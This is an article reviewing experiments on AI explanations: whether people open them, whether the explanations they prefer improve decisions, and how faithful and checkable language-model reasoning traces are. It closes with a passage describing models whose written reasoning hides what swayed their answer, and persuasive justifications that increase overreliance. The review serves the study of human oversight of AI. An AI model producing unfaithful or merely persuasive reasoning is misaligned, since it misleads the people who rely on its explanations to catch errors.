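Chan tested this by replacing the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even. Explanations were no more useful for earning the bonus than before, but the gap between the two pay groups nearly disappeared. The gap also shrank when Chan described the explanations as purely financial. People with money at stake therefore seem to have avoided explanations that might show discrimination, because knowing about it would make the profitable choice harder to justify.

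They had some reason to expect this. When the explanation showed that race and gender had raised the high-risk borrower's rating, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Altiorem reports this as a 40.6% increase, so the share must have risen from about 18% to 26%. The effect remained after Chan controlled for how accurate participants expected the AI to be. Participants seem to have objected to the discrimination without necessarily doubting the AI's forecast.

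Participants could also punish other people for their loan decisions, paying one cent for each dollar they took away. On average, they took 13.3% of the earnings of people whose pay depended on loan repayment and who had followed a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had affected the rating. Because punishing someone cost so little, the penalties are better evidence of disapproval than of willingness to give up money. The punishers came from the same sample, in which about half had chosen not to open the explanation themselves.

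Chan interprets the avoidance as willful ignorance. The phone-number test makes that a convincing reason for the difference between the pay groups, but it doesn't explain most of the skipping. Nearly half of the neutral participants also avoided the explanation, although they earned the same whichever borrower repaid. Some of them may also have wanted to avoid an uncomfortable discovery, but others may have been in a hurry or seen no use for the information.

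The results also come from online participants who had at most a dollar at stake. A bank employee might have a much larger bonus to protect, but could also lose their job for ignoring discrimination.

### Bidding for an explanation

Chan's second experiment removed the question of fairness and measured how much people would pay for an explanation. As Chan (2025), in *Value of AI Explanations*, describes the plan, 1,000 participants would predict whether a past applicant had repaid a loan. The AI had labelled the applicant a high risk, and participants could bid for a one-line explanation naming the main reason for the label. The experiment then went as follows:

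1. Participants made a first bid for the explanation.
2. They received a free private note about the applicant's two-year employment gap. The applicant had spent it on an accredited training programme and had not been fired.
3. They bid for the explanation again.

The bidding method, known as Becker-DeGroot-Marschak after its inventors, gives people a reason to bid what the explanation is worth to them. After someone bids, the researcher draws a random price. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the person buys the explanation at that price. Otherwise, they don't get it. If someone values the explanation at 30 cents, they could end up paying 40 if they bid 50, or miss the chance to buy it for 20 if they bid 10.

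The private note made the explanation more useful because the AI had learned from data in which an employment gap usually meant that someone had lost their job. Only the explanation could show whether the gap was the main reason for the label. If it was, the AI had probably misjudged this applicant. If the main reason was something else, such as a low income, the note gave little reason to doubt the label.

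Suppose there is an even chance that the gap was the main reason. A high-risk applicant normally defaults 80% of the time, but one whom the AI rated a high risk only because of a training course repays 80% of the time. A participant who reasons correctly would then expect to predict the outcome with the following accuracy:

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the note | 80% | 80% |
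| After reading the note | 50% | 80% |

Before reading the note, the participant should predict that the borrower will default whatever the explanation says, so the only reason to buy it is curiosity. After reading the note, the participant can only guess without the explanation, so it is worth 30 cents if a correct prediction pays $1.

But participants' bids fell by 25.6% after they read the note. Perhaps they thought the note had already explained the employment gap, leaving less to find out. Other participants received a short guide to the two possibilities, which showed that the note mattered only if the gap had caused the label. Their bids rose by 23.7%.

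Everyone made the two bids in the same order, so some of the fall may reflect fading interest in an applicant they had already considered. Fading interest can't explain why bids rose among people who read the guide, since they bid in the same order. However, the guide may have worked partly as an advertisement, because it walked people through a situation in which the explanation was useful. To check this, the plan was to show half of the participants any explanation they bought only after their prediction was final, when it could no longer help them. If the guide raised these participants' bids just as much, it was probably doing more than improving their reasoning.

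The same mistake could easily happen at work. Suppose an AI system flags a patient for possible heart damage, and the doctor knows that the patient ran a marathon the day before, which can raise some of the same blood markers. The doctor then has more reason to check whether the blood test caused the warning. If they instead feel they already know enough and don't open the explanation, their choice shows how useful they expected it to be, which may be very different from how useful it would have been.

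### Asking an adviser about a rental price

*Explanation Seeking and Anomalous Recommendation Adherence* (Jenkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a pricing experiment on how people respond to surprising advice from a person or an AI. Only about half of the participants asked for an explanation, even though it would not have revealed discrimination to them, as it could have to Chan's loan officers.

In Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights*, 363 business students played hosts renting out a property. The researchers told them that similar properties had rented for between $110 and $170. Each student chose a price, and either a human or an AI adviser recommended raising or lowering it. Students could ask for an explanation before setting the final price.

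All the recommendations would have increased the students' expected revenue. For example, a host with a 60% chance of renting a property at $150 can expect to earn $90. Lowering the price to $130 might raise the chance to 80% and expected earnings to $104. But the loss of $20 is easier to see than the benefit of a better chance of finding a tenant. Students were significantly less likely to accept advice to lower their price than advice to raise it. This reluctance was weaker when the advice came from an AI.

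Students were also less likely to ask for an explanation from the AI than from the human adviser. Jenkin and colleagues suggest that people consider AI more competent with data but less able to give an explanation they would understand. If so, someone may skip an explanation because they already trust the recommendation, or because they expect the explanation to be useless.

Students who asked for an explanation were about as likely to follow the advice as those who didn't, and many who asked kept their original price. The explanations may still have been persuasive, because the students chose whether to ask. Suppose sceptical students would accept 40% of recommendations without an explanation and 60% with one, while confident students accept 60% without asking. If only the sceptical students ask, both groups will accept 60%, and comparing them won't show that explanations raised acceptance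 among the sceptical students by 20 percentage points.

### Paying for explained advice

In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021) found that explanations can increase demand for the advice they come with. In their experiment, 449 Americans ran an imaginary lemonade stand. Each day they saw the weather forecast and the price of lemons and decided how many cups to make. They could then switch to the number an adviser recommended. They kept their winnings, at two US cents per game coin.

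One group received only the algorithm's recommended number. Three other groups also read that the number came from several years of data on lemonade stands. Of those three, one also read that the number was based on their past sales and market demand, and another read that the algorithm was 90% certain. A fifth group received advice that supposedly came from a human expert.

Near the end of the game, the researchers asked players how much they would pay to keep receiving advice. Players who had received only the algorithm's number offered an average of 1.005 coins (about 2.0 cents), while those who had also received an explanation offered 1.774 (about 3.5 cents). The algorithm's advice followed the same rules in every group, so the explanation must have made it seem more valuable.

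However, players paid for advice that came with an explanation and could not buy or skip the explanation separately. The explanations also contained almost nothing that could help a player spot a bad recommendation. A brief mention of past data raised offers about as much as the more detailed versions, which suggests that players took it as a sign of quality.

The explanations also made some players more forgiving of an error. On the seventh day, the algorithm told everyone to make ten cups, but no customers came. The next day, use of the advice fell by 41% among players who had seen no explanation, 16% among those who had read about their past sales, and 21% among those who had read that the algorithm was 90% certain. The algorithm soon became accurate again, so forgiving it helped players, but the same attitude would hurt them with a system that kept failing.

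Later in the game, players could let the algorithm choose the number of cups without showing them its recommendation. The share of players who used the algorithm, in either form, rose from 66% to 94%. Evidently, many people who seemed to value explained advice were happy not to see the advice when this saved them effort.

Asking people what they would pay for an explanation can give misleadingly low figures when they think they are owed one. *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (Olckers, Vidler and Walsh, 2022) reports a survey of 141 users of an Australian job site, which asked how much they would hypothetically pay for their ideal explanation of a past rejection. Most had reacted badly to getting no explanation, but 44% said they would pay nothing, and only 25% would pay more than 20 Australian dollars.

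Many respondents said they had already paid with the time they spent applying. One called paying for feedback "idiotic". About 40% said they would not apply again to an employer that had rejected them without an explanation. If they kept to it, that would be a real sacrifice for someone looking for work. Their answers of zero therefore seem to be protests against being charged. It might be better to ask people who think they have a right to an explanation how much they would accept to go without one.

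The survey can't show how common these views are, because only about 1% of the people invited took part, and those angry about a rejection had more reason to respond. It also asked about employers' decisions in general, whether or not an AI was involved.

Chan's bids are the best of these measures of how much people value an explanation, because participants put a price on the explanation alone and had to pay it. But the bids also depended on whether participants understood how the explanation could help.

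### How often people open explanations

The share of people who open an explanation varies widely between studies. In Hüholt's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (2026), almost everyone did. Participants said what they would do if a self-driving car could not avoid an accident, saw what the AI decided, and could then click to read why. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), 24 students used tutoring software that gave them hints and offered to explain each one.

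| Study | What the explanation was about | How often people opened it |
|---|---|---|
| Chan | A borrower's risk rating | About 45% of participants |
| Jenkin and colleagues | A recommended rental price | About half of participants |
| *Toward Personalized XAI* | A hint from tutoring software | Three quarters of hints, on average |
| Hüholt | A self-driving car's decision | 85–88% of participants |

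Time is probably one reason for the difference. Hüholt made everyone wait a minute and a half whether or not they read the explanation, so skipping it saved no time. Participants also saw only one unfamiliar scenario, which may have kept them curious. The result suggests that most people like to know why an AI did something when finding out takes no extra time. At work, reading an explanation usually leaves less time for other tasks.

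People may also be more interested in an explanation when the AI disagrees with them. In Hüholt's second experiment, when an accident would only damage property, 91% of participants opened the explanation if the AI had made a different choice from theirs, compared with 79% if it had made the same choice. The gap was much smaller when lives were at stake (87% and 85%), although this difference between the two kinds of accident could be due to chance.

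People don't necessarily read an explanation closely just because they opened it or it is on the screen. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an experiment with an attention test hidden inside an AI explanation, which 87% of those who saw it failed. That figure probably overestimates how many people ignore explanations in general. The researchers admit that they hid the test too well. It also appeared in the easiest task, after the AI had agreed with every participant's first answer, so participants had little reason to read on.

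In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), how often people clicked on or hovered over explanations in a tool for assessing fairness did not correlate with how well they understood the tool. Someone might open an explanation out of curiosity or because they were lost, so heavy use can be a bad sign too. Some participants who hurried past the explanations were overconfident. Participants also said they valued being able to return to the explanations later.

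### Whether the people who want explanations open them

Harvard Business School AI Institute cites, alongside Chan's results, a figure that 85% of businesses consider transparency critical to consumer trust. That figure can't show whether people who want explanations open them, because the businesses weren't the ones deciding whether to click.

Hüholt comes closest to comparing what people say with what the same people do. Just before choosing whether to open the explanation, participants rated how curious they were to read it. In both experiments, the more curious participants were more likely to open it. In the second, participants also rated statements such as "I wanted to obtain the most accurate possible understanding of the situation." Each extra point on this seven-point scale roughly tripled the odds of opening the explanation. Other things being equal, someone with a 75% chance of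 opening it would have had about a 91% chance with a score one point higher.

People who expected the explanation to be useful also opened it more often, while those who wanted to defend their own decision opened it less. General attitudes towards AI showed no consistent relationship with opening. People's answers did predict their behaviour, but the predictive answers were about a particular explanation that they could read within moments. Telling a researcher they were curious may also have made people feel inconsistent if they left the explanation closed. It would be much harder to predict opening from a general survey answer given months earlier.

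*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) found no such relationship among 19 intensive care doctors. The doctors treated a mannequin using AI recommendations about drug doses. Four kinds of explanation appeared beside each recommendation, and glasses tracked what the doctors looked at. Afterwards they rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings of each kind did not correlate with how often they looked at it.

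With only 19 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a link as strong as the one between trust and following advice in the fact-checking experiment. The doctors also rated the explanations after using them, and someone can learn a lot from a quick look at a clear chart. The study is a good reason to measure attention directly instead of relying on ratings, but it isn't strong evidence that the two are unrelated.

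*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* similarly reports that clinicians who rated the explanations as more useful were no more likely to follow the AI's suggestions. This could be sensible, because a useful explanation sometimes shows that the advice is wrong.

No published study appears to have compared whether people say they want AI to explain itself with whether the same people open explanations in an everyday product, although companies that offer AI systems could collect both kinds of data. It is therefore still unknown how well the survey answers described earlier predict ordinary use.

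A chatbot company could test fairly cheaply whether users who say they value explanations open them more often. It could ask a random sample how important explanations are to them, wait a few weeks so the question is no longer fresh, and then count how often each person opens the explanations beside their answers. If the correlation were as weak as the one between privacy concern and sharing information, about 500 users would usually be enough to detect it.

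## Explanations people like and explanations that improve decisions

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca and colleagues (2020) found that it can be a mistake for a company to show users two kinds of AI explanation and keep the one they prefer. The worry that people may prefer explanations that make errors harder to notice goes back largely to this work.

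### Photographs or a list of ingredients

In the main experiment, participants judged from photographs whether the fat content of each of 24 meals was above a certain percentage. A simulated AI system recommended answers, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

Sixty-five participants received explanations with the recommendations. They saw a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised in one half of the experiment, and four photographs of meals the AI had identified as similar in the other. Afterwards, they compared the two versions.

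| | Ingredient list | Example photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred this version | 63% | 37% |
| Trusted it more | 65% | 35% |
| Found it more helpful | 68% | 32% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

Most participants preferred the ingredient lists, but they did better with the photographs when the AI was wrong. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Anyone who compared the example photographs with the plate could see the mistake.

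The photographs didn't lead to significantly more correct answers overall. Taken at face value, the averages show a gain of 15 points when the AI was wrong and a loss of three when it was right, so the photographs would increase correct answers overall only if the AI was right less than about 83% of the time. The three-point loss could easily be due to chance. Still, a company might lose little by giving users the explanation they like if its system is very accurate, but could lose much more if the system often errs.

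People's preferences also depended on what they were doing. In a companion experiment, 183 people saw similar explanations but had to guess the AI's answer, a task researchers often use to evaluate explanations. This time 62% preferred the photographs. Eight of 11 people who did the original task while thinking aloud also preferred them, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention to the explanations. Someone who studies explanations carefully in a product demonstration may therefore prefer a different kind than they would while working.

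### Making people think before they see advice

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to reduce overreliance by changing how people received advice. They showed 199 Americans photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. The simulated AI picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

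In the simplest designs, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. Three other designs were meant to make people think first. Participants had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. Some participants also did the task without any AI. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient to replace:

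| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Think-first designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The think-first designs reduced overreliance but didn't improve decisions overall. Based on the averages, people using these designs found the correct ingredient about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. Thinking first may also have made them a little more likely to reject good advice. When the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI.

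Participants rated the think-first designs as significantly more complex. They also rated them slightly lower for trust and for wanting to use the system often, but these differences could be due to chance. The dislike was clearest among people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy demanding thought. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 on a five-point scale, and their wish to use the system often fell from 3.75 to 3.44, even though they benefited the most from the designs. People with a low need for cognition rated both kinds of design about equally.

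Participants who liked a system more also tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. This comes closer to testing whether liking a system predicts good decisions, but the people who liked the systems may have found the task harder, which would give them good reason to appreciate help even if it was sometimes wrong. Participants with a low need for cognition identified the right ingredient 44% of the time, compared with 67% for the others, and rated the systems slightly higher.

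Later work has not consistently supported making people decide first. In the student experiment by Spillner and colleagues, deciding first made people accept wrong advice more often.

### When explanations make all advice more convincing

The food experiments used a simulated AI and a task that few people face at work. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues studied a task closer to a professional decision. At a Chinese teaching hospital, 257 medical students each diagnosed 15 real cases. They estimated how likely each possible diagnosis was, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4, and then revised their estimates. The payment rule rewarded them for reporting what they believed.

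A randomly chosen group of students received GPT-4's advice with an explanation. The explanation raised their diagnostic accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when GPT-4 was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when GPT-4 was wrong.

These effects are almost the same size, but GPT-4 was right in 73.4% of cases. Over 1,000 cases, explanations would therefore add about 32 correct diagnoses when GPT-4 was right and remove about 12 when it was wrong. The net gain is about 1.9 percentage points. Khanna and colleagues put it at 3.2 points, the figure that results if the cases where GPT-4 was wrong are left out.

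With effects of this size, explanations would improve average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 52% of the time. But a hospital might still reject a small average gain if the extra mistakes included missed cancers and the extra correct answers were mostly about colds.

Explanations had the largest effects on students who were unsure of the diagnosis. These students had the most to learn from the AI but were also the least able to question it. They gained 13.8 points when the advice was right and lost 14.4 when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues emphasise the harm to this group, but the same calculation gives these students an average gain of about six points.

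Students revised their estimates as if explained advice were more accurate than it was, even when the advice was wrong. They also underestimated how persuasive the explanations would be, by 23% according to Khanna and colleagues. This is a problem for surveys that ask people whether explanations would help them, because people may know they want to understand the advice without realising how much the explanation will push them towards accepting it.

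Khanna and colleagues suggest giving explanations only when the AI's confidence is above some threshold, or only to less skilled users. They estimate that such policies would be worth 25–40% more than explaining every recommendation. A threshold would work only if the AI tended to be less confident when it was wrong, because mistakes made with high confidence would still come with persuasive explanations.

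### Written reasons for rejecting a proposal

In a field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for projects with a social purpose, explanations increased compliance with AI recommendations but did not improve decisions. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, had 228 people screen 48 proposals from a global health competition, making 3,002 decisions about which should advance to the next round. In some cases the screeners worked without AI, and in others they saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the proposal, either alone or with written reasons.

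Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to make the decision it recommended than screeners without it, and they made better decisions. Adding written reasons made them follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions further. Lane and colleagues found that screeners agreed with the AI more when the reasons were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. They also found some evidence that the reasons led screeners to reject unusual proposals with high potential.

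Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version of the research with a less favourable result. Recommendations alone improved decisions compared with unaided screening, but recommendations with reasons did not. Adding reasons led screeners to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have kept. In both versions, screeners complied more when recommendations came with written reasons, but made no better decisions than with recommendations alone.

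The expert panel is a reasonable standard, but it can't show which projects would have succeeded. Screeners who rejected a proposal the panel liked may have made a mistake or noticed a real weakness.

GPT-4's reasons also differed from the explanations in much of the earlier research. They were justifications that a reader would find plausible, but they didn't show what had caused the model's recommendation. The same concern applies to the reasoning that newer language models write before they answer.

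### Nurses who liked the explanations but accepted the same advice

People can welcome an explanation without changing what they do. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues recruited 16 staff at a hospital for *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (October 2026). Twelve were ward managers or assistant ward managers, and four were registered nurses.

The software suggested changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off when too many people were scheduled. Participants accepted or declined six suggestions without explanations and six with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing". The order varied between participants.

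Participants were generally positive about the explanations, although their questionnaire ratings of the versions with and without explanations did not differ significantly. On average, they accepted 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without. Their confidence in their decisions also barely changed.

Eye-tracking glasses showed that participants looked at the explanations. The share of time they spent looking at the advice rose from a median of 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations reduced the need to check the plan.

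That could save a busy manager time, or it could let a bad suggestion through. The experiment can't show which, because the researchers counted how many suggestions people accepted but not whether those decisions were right. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, people shown explanations were also less likely to open all the evidence.

With 16 participants, the study would probably have missed a change in acceptance smaller than about one suggestion in six. It is good evidence that people can read and appreciate explanations without greatly changing their decisions, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect.

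### What explanations add on average

In a single experiment, explanations can look helpful or harmful depending on the task and the AI's mistakes. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines results from 27 articles in which people chose between fixed categories, such as borrowers who will repay and those who won't. It compares people who received both AI advice and explanations with two other groups.

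| Compared with | Participants | Average improvement from explained advice |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 4,589 | 0.52 standard deviations |
| People with unexplained AI advice | 7,706 | 0.09 standard deviations |

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between people. If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.52 standard deviations means that about 70% of people with explained advice would do better than the average person without AI. The improvement of 0.09 means that about 54% of them would do better than the average person with unexplained advice. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's advice, and very little from the explanation.

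Even the small figure may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example by checking whether it assigned people to groups properly. Explanations improved performance by 0.28 standard deviations in the studies with the highest risk, but by only 0.05 in those with the lowest, which was not distinguishable from zero. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles, which Haag cites, also found that people did slightly better with explained advice than with unexplained advice, but the difference could have been due to chance.

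The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average effect was 0.11 for explanations that showed which facts influenced the AI's output, 0.07 for examples of similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. That example photographs worked better in the food experiment is therefore not a reason to use examples everywhere. The photographs helped people notice one kind of mistake in that task, where the AI had failed to recognise what was on the plate.

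Haag's analysis covers only the accuracy of people's choices. An explanation that leaves accuracy unchanged could still help people decide faster, or help them learn to make the decision without AI. Haag also excluded studies that gave explanations only after the task, to help people learn for the next one.

### Explanations that did help

Some experiments have found larger benefits. In the main food experiment, people who saw explanations gave correct answers 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only recommendations. The recommendation-only group had just 19 people, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same main results. When people preferred ingredient lists, they were choosing between two explanations that, taken together, seem to have been better than none.

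*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that visual annotations helped clinicians make better decisions with AI advice. Clinicians also lost more accuracy by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice. In that situation, an explanation can help simply by making people accept the AI's recommendations more often. It can also help by pointing clinicians to something they can judge for themselves, such as a dark patch on a scan.

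As in the used-car experiment, overall accuracy can't show which of these happened. But an annotation that helps clinicians inspect the scan would still be useful if the AI got worse, because they might notice that the AI kept marking healthy tissue.

### Whether the user can check the answer

The most promising account of these results is that an explanation's effect depends on whether it lets the user check the AI's answer. *In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they make this possible. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) similarly concludes that explanations help or hurt depending on whether readers can check them.

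Suppose an AI travel planner recommends changing trains at Leeds. It could explain that the route is convenient and popular, or that the first train arrives at 10:02 and the second leaves at 10:10. Both explanations may sound helpful, but only the second gives the traveller times to check against the timetable, which could show that the connection is impossible.

The screening experiment offers some support for this view. An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), separated recommendations based on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, from those based on subjective criteria, which require personal judgement. Written reasons made no significant difference to how often screeners followed the AI on objective criteria, but raised compliance by 12 percentage points on subjective ones. Experts and non-experts responded in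 much the same way.

The written reasons were most persuasive on questions such as whether an idea was original enough, where screeners had the least to check them against. For objective decisions, such as whether a fact was missing, screeners could check the application, and the reasons didn't make them more compliant. This doesn't show that the reasons improved those decisions.

The medical students' results also fit. In the typical explanation Khanna and colleagues describe, the AI recommends a diagnosis because of certain symptoms. A student can confirm that the patient has those symptoms, but judging whether they point to that diagnosis takes the medical knowledge that would have made the advice less necessary. It makes sense that the least certain students were also the easiest to mislead.

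People may do better without an explanation they can't check. SmarterArticles describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus and two colleagues in which people caught a language model's mistakes 16.2% of the time after reading its fluent explanation, and 37.5% of the time when they saw only the model's estimate of how likely it was to be right. But in a revised version of the paper, the researchers reported that the differences between the four kinds of support they tested narrowly missed statistical significance. They also changed the title, which had called the result a "persuasion paradox", and concluded that no single kind of support works everywhere.

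Estimates of uncertainty can be hard to use as well. Rollwagen and colleagues also showed the hospital staff forecasts of how many nurses each shift would need. When the forecasts included shaded bands to show uncertainty, participants often misread the bands, and their average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. Lower confidence would be useful if it led people to plan more carefully for uncertain days, but many couldn't identify those days.

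People don't always check an AI's answer when they can. In the carbohydrate experiment, the AI's mistakes came from failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so participants could have compared the list with the photograph and seen that one was missing. Yet when the advice appeared immediately, they found the right ingredient in only 8% of these cases. The think-first designs raised this to 27% with the same explanations, which suggests that many people could have found the mistake but hadn't looked for it.

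How easily people can make the comparison probably matters too. In principle, people could also check the ingredient lists in the fat experiment, since a person who reads "bacon" can look for bacon on the plate. The example photographs may have worked better because a mismatch between two pictures is easier to see. People preferred the lists, so they don't necessarily recognise which explanation makes checking easier.

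The evidence for this condition is still indirect. In the meta-analysis, Haag didn't classify explanations by whether users could check them. Haag also offers another account, that an explanation helps if its form suits the thinking the task requires. The two accounts overlap, because a form that suits the task will often make errors easier to spot.

One of Haag's results is also hard to reconcile with both accounts. Removing five unusual results from the comparison with unexplained advice eliminated most of the variation between studies beyond chance, while the average effect stayed small. If explanations helped greatly in some tasks and did serious harm in others, the remaining results should have varied more. Perhaps few of the explanations in these studies made the answer easy to check. If so, the studies provide little evidence about what a better explanation could do.

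A direct test would keep the AI's advice the same and vary only whether people could check the explanation. For example, an AI system could answer questions about a long contract, with some users reading a fluent summary of its reasons and others reading a summary of the same length with the relevant clause highlighted in the contract. If the highlighted clause helped people reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, that would be strong evidence that being able to check an explanation improves decisions. The researchers could also ask each user which version they preferred, and see whether those who chose the highlighted clause were the ones who used it to catch mistakes.

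## The written reasoning of language models

A language model can write an explanation for almost any answer it gives. Users usually see one of three kinds of text:

- the full reasoning trace, which some models, such as DeepSeek's R1, make available
- a summary of the trace, which is usually much shorter
- a justification, which a model writes after the answer to argue that the answer is right

According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries instead of the original reasoning traces.

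A summary can leave out the part a careful reader most needs. In an example from their study, R1 solves a calculus problem in a long trace that carries out each step and checks more than once that a rule applies. The summary covers most of the same material but replaces the working for the final integral with the words "After performing the necessary calculations". A reader who suspected an error there would have to redo the calculation.

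### Why the text may not match how the model got its answer

A model produces its answer through a very large number of numerical calculations, and its reasoning trace contains only the words it wrote along the way. Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice question and mentions that a friend thinks the answer is B. That remark might sway the model towards B, while the trace argues for B without mentioning the friend. Researchers call a trace "faithful" if it reflects what led to the answer, and Palod and colleagues cite several studies that found unfaithful traces.

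Summaries have the same problem and can add errors. Justifications have the weakest connection to the original process. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the justifications for R1's answers after seeing only the question and the answer.

Researchers can test a trace by changing it. If they replace "7 × 8 = 56" with "7 × 8 = 54" and the model still gives its original answer, that line probably had little effect on the answer. If such changes reliably alter the answer, the trace is more plausibly connected to the decision, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) explains. Even a faithful trace can contain bad reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* also describes training methods that give the written steps more influence on the answer, so unfaithfulness isn't a fixed property of all models.

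Readers are poor at identifying which steps in a model's written reasoning influenced later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured which earlier steps influenced a given step, then asked people to identify them. Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. On questions where participants largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time.

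How much a trace's faithfulness matters depends on why someone is reading it. A customer checking a phone bill needs correct steps, whether or not the model used them to reach its answer. A rejected loan applicant who wants to know whether her gender counted against her needs a faithful account, and reading an unfaithful one more closely won't help her. Most user studies of traces involve readers like the customer, who are trying to work out whether an answer or a step is right.

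### Finding a mistake in the reasoning

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for presenting a model's reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered arithmetic problems, factual questions and logic puzzles in each format. The researchers kept only the problems it got right in all six, then inserted one mistake, such as a wrong sum or a false assumption, into some of the texts.

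The 50 participants, whom the researchers recruited in university classes, each worked on three problems and saw all six formats for each. On one problem they looked for mistakes. At the end they chose the format they had found most helpful overall for evaluating AI output. These are the results for the four formats with the most votes:

| Format | Most helpful overall | Noticed a planted mistake | Picked the right step | False alarm on correct reasoning |
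|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, then the working | 13 of 50 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 5 of 26 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 11 of 50 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 2 of 26 |
| A series of smaller questions | 11 of 50 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 5 of 24 |
| A general template, then the working | 7 of 50 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 27 | 4 of 23 |

People almost always noticed that something was wrong in every format, though Lim and colleagues counted "I cannot determine" as noticing. But they found the faulty step in 88% of the flawed plain texts and only 50% of the flawed texts with a plan. Perhaps a plan and its working state the same idea twice, so readers who sense a mistake point to the wrong place.

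Lim and colleagues report no significance tests. If plans and plain text were equally good, a gap as large as 12 against 21 would appear only about once in a hundred experiments, so the difference is probably real. However, the study made many comparisons, and some large gaps will arise by chance. Plain text beat the general template by slightly more than it beat the plan. But its lead over the series of smaller questions could easily be chance, and the numbers of false alarms differ by at most three.

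The preference is also slight. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer reasoning laid out as a plan or split into smaller questions to plain text, but the plan won by only two votes and the smaller questions tied with plain text. The two structured formats together got 24 votes to plain text's 11, but they would get about twice as many even if people chose at random.

Participants' overall favourite format predicted poorly where they would find mistakes, but their answers to narrower questions about finding mistakes predicted it fairly well. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made it easiest to identify where the reasoning went wrong, 13 people chose the smaller questions, 10 chose plain text and 5 chose the plan. Participants had located mistakes best in the smaller questions and the plain text. Plain text also got the most votes for making wrong steps easy to detect.

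Sixteen people said the plan made them feel most confident when deciding whether to trust the reasoning, and four said so of plain text. This is better evidence for the researchers' worry than the overall vote is, because a layout that makes people feel sure without helping them find mistakes could do harm.

Participants also rated how likely they would be to check each text before using it for a real decision, on a scale from 1 (definitely) to 5 (not at all). The average was 1.84 for a direct answer, 2.44 for plain steps and 2.64 for the plan. These are only stated intentions, but they fit the fact-checking experiment described earlier, in which people who read explanations were less likely to open all the evidence.

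The texts in this study were about four steps long, so "plain step-by-step text" here means something far shorter than a real reasoning trace. The formats also weren't always tested the same way. For the factual questions, Lim and colleagues planted mistakes in only two of the six formats, because the others couldn't be edited cleanly.

### Judging an answer to a problem one can't solve

Palod and colleagues studied what happens when people can't work out the answer themselves, as they can with school arithmetic. They gave high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

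The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the full trace, a summary, a justification, or arguments both for and against the answer.

The study gives two figures from which one can work out how often people accepted wrong answers. Recall is the share of right answers that people accepted. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right. Since half of the answers were wrong:

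Share of wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

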